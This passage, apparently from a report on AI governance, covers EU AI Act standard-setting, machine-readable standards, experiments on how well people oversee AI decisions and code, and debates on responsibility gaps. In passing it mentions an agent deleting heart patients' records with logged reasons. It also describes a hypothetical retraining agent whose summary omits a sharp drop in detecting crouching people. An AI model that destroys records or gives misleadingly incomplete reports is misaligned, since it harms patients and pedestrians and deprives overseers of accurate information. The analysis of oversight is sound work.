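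Standards for general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents help to build, are further behind. As of October the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Why agreement takes so long

A European standard starts as a working group's draft. National standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in their country can comment, and the working group decides what to do about each comment. The aim is consensus, which in standards work means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text. Unanimity is not required. For AI Act standards, the Commission checks the text before the enquiry and again after publication.

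Even when the drafters agree, a standard can take a long time to be cited in the Official Journal. The working group for EN 18286 approved the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the citation took effect exactly a year later.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and holding the public enquiry | 14 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 100 |
| Dealing with comments and adopting the standard | 22 January to 12 July 2026 | 171 |
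| Publication, the Commission's decision and citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 94 |

At the same pace, a standard whose enquiry ends after mid-March 2027 would take legal effect only after the rules for stand-alone systems start to apply on 2 December. Companies need the text well before then, because they may have to change their products and keep new records.

Other subjects have been more contentious. ETUC reports that in December 2025 the group working on risk management was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. At 15 minutes each, discussing them would take more than 100 hours. The Commission also found that the cybersecurity draft needed many improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. The drafts also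 depend on each other, because a company could be unable to follow both the risk and dataset standards if they defined the same term differently.

### Private drafters and public law

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the AI committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The participants include organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers but cannot vote and do not draft.

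Outsiders cannot find out whom the experts work for or read the minutes of their meetings. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. The group cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argues that the drafting of these standards should therefore be open too. It wants the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients. It also claims that a few large companies dominate the work.

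In its reply, the European Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, which it can refuse to do. Parliament and national governments can object to a cited standard, and anyone can comment at the public enquiry. The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that writing technical requirements takes technical knowledge. Its own expert groups have rules against conflicts of interest, but applying them to the committee would exclude any company that makes AI systems. It answered the charge of dominance with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

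The survey is weak evidence, because the Commission has no official figures to check it against, and an "independent" expert could still have clients in the industry. The argument about conflicts of interest is sound but isn't a reason to withhold names, since the committee could publish its experts' employers without excluding anybody. The power to refuse a standard is also limited in practice, because if a legal deadline is close and the only available text is flawed, refusing it leaves companies with nothing to follow. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in such cases, but it had no plans to do so when it replied.

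The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. She pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court has not ruled on whether the public interest in reading standards extends to minutes and lists of participants.

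### Standards that machines can read

Today an engineer usually reads a standard, works out which clauses apply and copies the requirements into the company's own software. ISO and IEC want computers to do more of this. Their joint programme is called SMART, for standards that are machine applicable, readable and transferable, and it describes progress as a series of levels. For a clause on event logs, the levels would work roughly like this:

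| Level | Form of the standard | What a computer can do with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper | Nothing |
| 1 | Digital document, such as a PDF | Search for the word "log" |
| 2 | Text with its structure marked up | Extract the clause and its heading |
| 3 | Text with its meaning marked up | List each requirement on logs, who must meet it and which definitions it uses |
| 4 | Content that software can interpret | Compare a product's logs with the requirements and report any breach |

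A German version of the scale adds a fifth level, at which machines would also help revise the standard. Standards bodies already produce many texts at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 exist mostly as pilots and plans, and few older standards are easy to convert, because they were written for readers who could fill in the gaps.

Computer security is further ahead in automating checks. NIST publishes OSCAL, a format for recording security requirements, an organisation's plan for meeting them and the results of an assessment as structured data. Programs can then check every day whether, for example, a database is encrypted, while an auditor might visit once a year. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a risk assessment was thorough. Software could confirm that the documents EN 18286 requires exist, but it would struggle to judge their quality.

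### Turning a duty to keep logs into a program

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. To check this automatically for the triage model, an engineer first has to decide what counts as an event and what an entry should contain. The result might be three conditions, where r is a recommendation by the model and e is a log entry:

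for every r there is exactly one e with e.case = r.case

e.time, e.model_version, e.recommendation and e.nurse_decision are not empty

e.deleted ≥ e.created + 184 days

Even the 184-day limit is a choice, because six months can last from 181 to 184 days, depending on the starting date. A limit of 183 days would sometimes let a hospital delete an entry one day early.

Suppose the model makes 12,000 recommendations in a month and the log contains 11,940 entries. The program finds the 60 missing entries in seconds. A person who checked 50 recommendations at random would have a 78% chance of finding none of them, since 0.995^50 is about 0.78. The program also applies the same test to every hospital. But it cannot check whether an entry is true. The agent that deleted the heart patients' records logged a reason for every deletion, and a check for empty fields would have passed them all.

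The word "appropriate" does not appear in the program. A family may not learn for two years that the model assigned low priority to a relative. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could no longer explain the decision. Yet keeping every patient's data for ten years would create a privacy risk. The right retention period depends on how long people have to bring a claim, how sensitive the data are and how often old entries help find faults.

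The drafters could replace "appropriate" with a number, say 36 months. This would make the rule easy to check, but the period would be too long for some systems and too short for others, and a technical committee would have settled a question that the legislature left open. They could instead require the provider to record its reasons for the period it chose. A program could confirm that the provider gave a reason, but it would accept even a weak one, such as "we have always done it this way".

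The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards makes the choice harder. Under it, drafters should use wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, specify reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A number meets the first two criteria but arguably interprets the law, while "appropriate" avoids interpretation but fails the first two. A language model could assess the company's reasons, but it might assess the same reasons differently after an update, so the test would no longer be reproducible. It would be better for software to check the six-month minimum and for a named person to approve and justify any longer period.

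### AI help with drafts and comments

AI could also help before a standard is finished. The European committee has a forum that looks for inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between drafts, partly by comparing how they use the same terms. Language models are well suited to a first pass at this. They could also group the 400 requests on risk management by clause, identify duplicates and suggest replies. The experts would be free to reject any suggestion, and they could spend more of their meetings on the points they disagree on.

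In 2025, NIST began piloting a different way to save time. It prepares preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", with the help of public comments and then passes them to a standards body. The early topics were how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. The project does not depend on AI-written text. People can contribute to a zero draft without joining a committee, and the committee starts with a text it can revise. But its members still have to agree, and they may reopen any choice in the draft.

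The timetable of EN 18286 gives an idea of how much time AI could save. If software had halved the 171 days between the enquiry and adoption, the whole process would have taken about nine months instead of twelve. Much of the remaining time is for people in many countries to read the text and respond. Machine translation would also save little time under the reformed process, because translators will work while national bodies prepare for and hold the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC's reforms rely on shorter votes and on doing more tasks at the same time.

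Checking could also use up the savings. Language models sometimes invent references, and an invented one in a standard could send companies looking for a test method that does not exist. If a draft contains 60 references and each has a 1% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 45%. Software can catch most of these errors by looking up each reference in a catalogue. It is less likely to catch a real reference that does not support the requirement it is cited for.

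Substantive choices are harder to notice because they may look like editing. Suppose a consumer group asks for patients to be told when a model has ranked them, and a hospital association asks for clearer information for users. A drafting model might combine the two comments into a requirement that "users" receive clear information. Both sides might accept that wording at a glance, but under the AI Act the user is the hospital, so it leaves out the patients' request. A committee can reduce this risk by keeping every original comment next to the summary and asking each commenter to confirm that the summary is fair.

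AI-generated comments could also overwhelm the experts who have to answer them. In 2021, before modern chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules were fake. European standards have some protection because comments pass through national bodies. In a presentation published by the Council of the EU in 2025, the AI committee asked those bodies to ensure that comments were high quality and reflected a national consensus. This filter can stop thousands of copies of one letter, but it will be less effective against a company that uses AI to produce 300 different, technically competent objections that each deserve an answer.

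Existing rules limit how experts can use AI, although the provisions that the Commission and the standards bodies cited to the Ombudsman do not deal specifically with AI. CEN and CENELEC working documents should stay within the participating organisations, so an expert who pastes a draft into a public chatbot is probably breaking the rules. The code of conduct also protects participants' identities and affiliations, so sending a meeting recording to an outside transcription service is risky. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, but may be unable to do so for text that a model has generated or copied from someone else's work.

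These restrictions matter less to a large AI company, which can run its own model on its own computers and analyse every draft without sending it to an outside service. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part. The standards bodies could reduce this inequality by giving all participants the same secure tool and publishing a record of how they used it. They would also have to decide who may use the machine-readable versions of finished standards, and at what price. The court's 2024 judgment covered access to the text of harmonised standards but did not settle whether the public can also demand a version that software can apply.

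## Experiments on people who oversee automated decisions

Companies often answer worries about automation by promising that a person will check the result. Researchers have tested how well students, teachers, bankers and programmers do this. The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But reviewers can also change outputs that were right, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake.

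### When review helps

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who fixes 40% of the errors removes 20 of them. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds about 48 errors. The total is then about 78, compared with 50 without review.

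The better the machine, the more careful the reviewer has to be with outputs that are already right:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | How many times higher c must be than s | Highest s at which a reviewer who fixes 40% of errors still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

This assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is often untrue. In a hospital, sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than examining a healthy one too early. If correcting an error prevents ten times as much harm as changing a correct decision to a wrong one causes, the reviewer in the example prevents 200 units of harm and causes about 48, so the review is worthwhile.

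An organisation can also improve accuracy by choosing which outputs people check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, while people recruited online averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

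The inequality explains why, since c must be at least about 7 times s across all the sentences but only 1.5 times s on the 280 doubtful ones. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked a confidence cut-off that gave some of the best results on these same sentences. The method also works only if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Deference and selective acceptance

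In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could use an estimate from other people or from a statistical model. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average. When the students could not adjust the estimate, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

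Human control therefore made the algorithm more popular, but the students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the estimates with large errors, they tended to change them less. Someone responsible for catching serious errors should do the opposite. The students had little information beyond a short profile, so they probably couldn't tell which estimates were badly wrong.

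*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with a much easier task, in which 1,339 Greek teachers checked a grade. They saw a student's work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had.

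When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they believed the proposed mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they believed it came from AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

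The label explains only part of why teachers stayed too close to the mark of 5. If every teacher had left it unchanged, the gap would have been 3 points, so the average teacher removed only about half of the error even when the mark seemed to come from a colleague. People generally stay close to a number they are given, regardless of who supplies it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. This is plausible but weakly supported, because the teachers answered questions about the grader only after choosing their own mark, and on average they rated the AI less able than a colleague. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that enthusiasm for technology makes someone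 a better overseer.

Recruiters and lenders don't have a list of correct answers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 other people did timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" kind took them into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

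Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. Some had no AI, some had the fair adviser and some had the generic one. Professionals followed the fair and generic advisers equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair adviser, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, and with the generic adviser they discriminated against women.

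The professionals often went against the AI's advice, however. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either adviser every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people accepted advice selectively, overriding the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred and following the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. They cite similar work, including a 2023 study in which public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

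Their own figures support a milder version of this conclusion. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it, so the AI added its own influence to their prejudices rather than amplifying them. Human review of this kind does little to protect against a biased AI, and a reviewer's bias can still affect decisions when the AI is fair, though the AI offers some protection.

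### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to warn people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of them. Participants then classified more samples without it. The first experiment had 175 students and the second had 198 people recruited online. These were the error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

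| What participants heard about the AI | With the AI's advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |

The general warning in the second experiment cut errors by almost half, and part of the benefit lasted after the AI was removed. In the first experiment, participants who were told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than uninformed ones only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The difference between those told "20% wrong" and those told "80% correct" could have been due to chance. Error rates on the other samples hardly changed, so the information did not make people reject good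 advice. In terms of the inequality, c rose and s stayed about the same.

A third experiment added people who worked without AI from the start. They made fewer errors than participants who had both the AI and the warning. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, and the warning only partly offset the harm from the AI's biased advice.

Knowing that a machine makes mistakes also does not help people find a particular mistake. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, yet followed its bad advice most often. Gaudeul and colleagues told their professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the AI still influenced their choices. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, who helped run the experiment on teachers, says people need to learn how and when their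 own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme for this.

Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people AI advice on classifying prices, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced it. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But transparency also made them think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice more often.

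An explanation's effect seems to depend on whether it gives people something to check or tells them what to think. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the 280 doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were 86% accurate if the AI was right but less accurate than unaided people if it was wrong. Only search results with selected quotations improved overall accuracy. With those, people reached the right verdict on 64% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged and the wrong verdict on 21% of those it had judged correctly. That makes c about three times s, twice the ratio the inequality requires for these sentences.

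Taking a majority vote among several people who saw the quotations raised accuracy further, to 84.5% on the doubtful sentences and 91.3% for the whole system. In a later round, after the raters had become more skilled, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

A court system could use the same approach. Courts issue default judgments when a defendant does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an assistant that supports reviewers with citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than 25%. The reviewers were checking legal requirements with a machine's help, which is easier to do well than checking a machine's finished decision.

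In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, and it did not matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Participants were more likely to accept errors when they had to type in the correct value for each one they flagged. A review screen should therefore let people reject an output with one click and correct it later.

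A person's attitude to AI before the experiment best predicted their accuracy. Sceptics found more errors, and people who liked automation accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer could consider this when choosing reviewers, but should also measure how often sceptics reject correct outputs.

The evidence on how telling people they are responsible affects their oversight is older or indirect. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described a similar effect at work. One said that being accountable meant reading the AI's output line by line, and that AI had made the work harder. Responsibility may therefore improve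 checking, but only while people have the time and energy for it.

### Reviewing machine-written code

Programmers can misjudge AI-written code even though they can run it, which should give them an advantage over a teacher or a banker. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

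If the programmers had changed every assertion they thought was wrong, they would have corrected 49% of the wrong assertions (c) and made 26% of the correct ones wrong (s). Review would then have reduced errors only if more than about 35% of the assertions were initially wrong. Real reviewers would do less harm because they can investigate a suspicious assertion before changing it, though each false alarm still takes time.

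In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 participants use and oversee a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), close to the reviewer's rate in the example above.

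Most participants did try to check the code, and the researchers traced where their efforts stopped:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Several participants produced a result that exposed a defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

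Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners spent up to 60% more time on labelled passages, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

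These studies leave out the pressure of a real workplace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that was trying to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covers 196,212 changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

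| Share of code changes that received | Early in the period | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As at Anthropic, the problem was the volume of work, which the company handled mainly by moving it to automated reviewers. People still reviewed AI-written changes with care. Changes labelled as AI-written attracted about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developers, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

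The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The lost human reviews may have been catching few defects, or the automated reviewers may have caught as many. But reversals are a crude measure, because a defect may go unnoticed for months or an engineer may fix it without reversing the original change.

### From single judgements to thousands of changes

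The experiments probably overstate how alert a working engineer would be to rare errors. In the study of teachers, every proposed mark was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two thirds of the agent's programs had a defect, and the biased medical AI was wrong one time in six. An engineer who approves hundreds of sound changes between serious defects has much less reason to stay suspicious.

Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that seeing a program work correctly quickly makes people less suspicious. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

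Time is another limit. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An engineer with 30 such tasks a day would need 5.4 hours at the slower pace and 2.9 hours at the faster one. Working with AI can also be tiring. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's mental workload, regardless of code size or experience. It attributes the increase to having to understand the code and also compare it with what the AI told them.

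Other differences favour the working engineer, who knows the company's software, can ask colleagues and sees what goes wrong later. Feedback may be especially valuable. After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three programs had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some participants may have improved simply because they realised that the study contained traps.

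A long training run resembles these experiments even less. An engineer watching one has to judge a process that lasts for days, and the worst faults, such as a filter that removes patients with a rare condition, may not show in the scores. Lim and colleagues showed that human instructions partway through a run can help, but none of the experiments tests whether an engineer would notice on the tenth uneventful day that one was needed. Even for ordinary code review, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes.

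Companies can measure their own reviewers without waiting for those studies. They could add known defects and known sound changes to the review queue, and remove the defects before release. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 planted defects and spoiled 10 of 500 sound changes, c would be 40% and s 2%, and review would reduce errors as long as more than about 5% of the agents' changes were defective. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the agents improved, because the same reviewers could then introduce more errors than they removed.

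## Arguments about responsibility for what machines decide

A reviewer who had little chance of finding a fault may not deserve the blame for it, and it is not obvious who does. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. Every night an agent retrains the robots' vision model on the day's images, and the next morning an engineer decides whether to release the new version. One night the agent discards 1,200 images, including most of the company's pictures of people crouching, because their labels look unreliable.

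The test set has 20,000 images, of which 40 show someone crouching. The old model recognised the person in 36 of these and the new one in only 10. The 26 additional misses lower overall accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and gains elsewhere more than make up for them. The agent's one-page summary lists the rise in accuracy from 98.1% to 98.4% and does not mention crouching people. The results for each category are in a log that would take most of a day to read, but the head of operations, who set up the process, allows ten minutes for the review. The engineer approves the update. That afternoon a robot runs into a man tying his shoelaces and breaks his wrist.

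### Matthias's argument from control

The argument that nobody may be responsible for such an injury goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does, because experience changes the rules it acts on.
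3. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, no person is responsible.

Matthias supports the first premise by pointing to how people already assign responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, written or unwritten, transfer control to the user by describing what the product will do, and nobody can write such instructions for a machine that will keep changing.

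Matthias supports the second premise with a history of programming in which people lose control step by step. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. When software writes software, another layer of machine-made code comes between the programmers and their product. In one of his examples, a robot pet learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child.

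Matthias also considers having an expert check the machine's decisions. This is often impossible or too expensive, and if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine. The delivery company's ten-minute review is a compromise, since a full review would take the engineer all day, every day.

This argument implies that nobody is responsible for the broken wrist if nobody could have foreseen the effect of deleting the images. But the second premise fits this case less well than it fits the case of the robot pet. The vision model stopped changing before the engineer approved it, and the log contained the warning. The engineer lacked control largely because of the ten-minute limit, which the head of operations chose.

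### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Matthias discusses only the people around the machine. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also asks whether the machine itself could be responsible. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There are three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. Otherwise, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
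- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle. The more the weapon chooses its own targets, however, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires a being that can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves. He adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

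Critics have raised two objections to the claims about the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the idea that there would be nobody to punish. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent, because a machine that really made decisions would also be responsible for them. Neither objection helps much with the delivery robot, because nobody would seriously propose punishing it.

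The moral premise is also hard to transfer to a delivery company. Sparrow thinks an army owes its enemies someone who will answer for its choice to kill, but a delivery company does not choose to injure anyone. Sparrow's remarks on existing weapons are more useful here. He says these weapons are still much like long-range artillery, which may miss, and that the officer who orders their use is responsible for the result. By that comparison, the head of operations is responsible for the injury.

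Sparrow doubts that human approval solves the problem. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but still rely on a computer that has wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as an enemy. The engineer who read the one-page summary was in much the same position.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply is that people can be to blame for an injury without foreseeing that particular injury. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though they could not have predicted which one. The head of operations could not have known that a man would tie his shoelaces in front of a robot, but could have known that frequent retraining sometimes creates blind spots. If one update in 100 created a blind spot, the chance of at least one in a year of nightly updates would be 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%.

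Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they do not guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion. That is true, but a person can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. This reply does not cover every injury, however. If the robots had replaced vans that injured far more people, and the company had tested every update properly, using them would have been reasonable rather than reckless, even if one later injured someone.

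A company could also have a senior person agree in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. The injured man would then have someone to question, and that person would have a strong reason to improve the tests. But agreeing to be accountable does not make someone guilty of a mistake they did not make, and the agreement would accomplish little if the person had no power to stop a release.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but the parents may ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that the driver did their best and could not stop in time. In Kiener's view, people are answerable in this sense whenever they caused a harm and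 had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

The engineer, the head of operations and the agent's developers all contributed to the broken wrist, and all had a duty to protect pedestrians. Each therefore has a duty to answer for the injury. Sharing that duty does not reduce it, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger one. In practice, the injured man might receive several partial explanations from people who each blame someone else.

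Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest. Kiener separates answering for harm from deserving blame, while Matthias counts both as responsibility and thinks both require control. If Kiener is right, someone can answer for harm without having had control, but there may still be harm for which no one deserves blame. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) that much of the debate repeats older disagreements about what responsibility is.

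Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. In Tigard's view, responsibility is a flexible process, which suggests that people can adapt it to new technology as they have before. The philosopher Peter Königs asks why the gaps should worry anyone even if they exist. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) goes further and welcomes some of them, because they could spare people choices in which every option is bad. That is hardly a defence of the delivery company, which faced no such choice and could have spent longer on the review.

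Matthias agrees that some accidents are nobody's fault and notes that societies spread their cost through taxes and insurance, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. This depends partly on how companies organise their work, since a responsibility gap caused by a ten-minute review, unlike bad luck, can be avoided.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) treats the responsibility gap as something designers can prevent. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

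The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, even when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its usual pictures but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The delivery robot has a similar fault. People want it to stop for anyone in its way, but it reliably stops only for those who are upright.

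The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may justifiably blame them for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, there is still a responsibility gap.

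The delivery company could easily end up with the same division. Its developers may know that the agent tends to discard unusual images but think releases are the engineer's responsibility. The engineer may accept that responsibility but believe the summary covers everything important. In that case the robot meets neither condition, and no individual fully controls it.

Under the theory, people also have duties before anything goes wrong. Operators should check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should not make this check unduly difficult. A summary that hides a fall from 36 correct answers to 10 makes the check very difficult. Some remedies lie outside the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians, and the delivery company could restrict its robots to routes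 with few people.

A weakness of the theory is the phrase "in a position to understand". The engineer had access to the log, so a strict reader could say the engineer was in that position, but a more generous reader would ask how much anyone can learn from such a log in ten minutes.

### Blaming the nearest person

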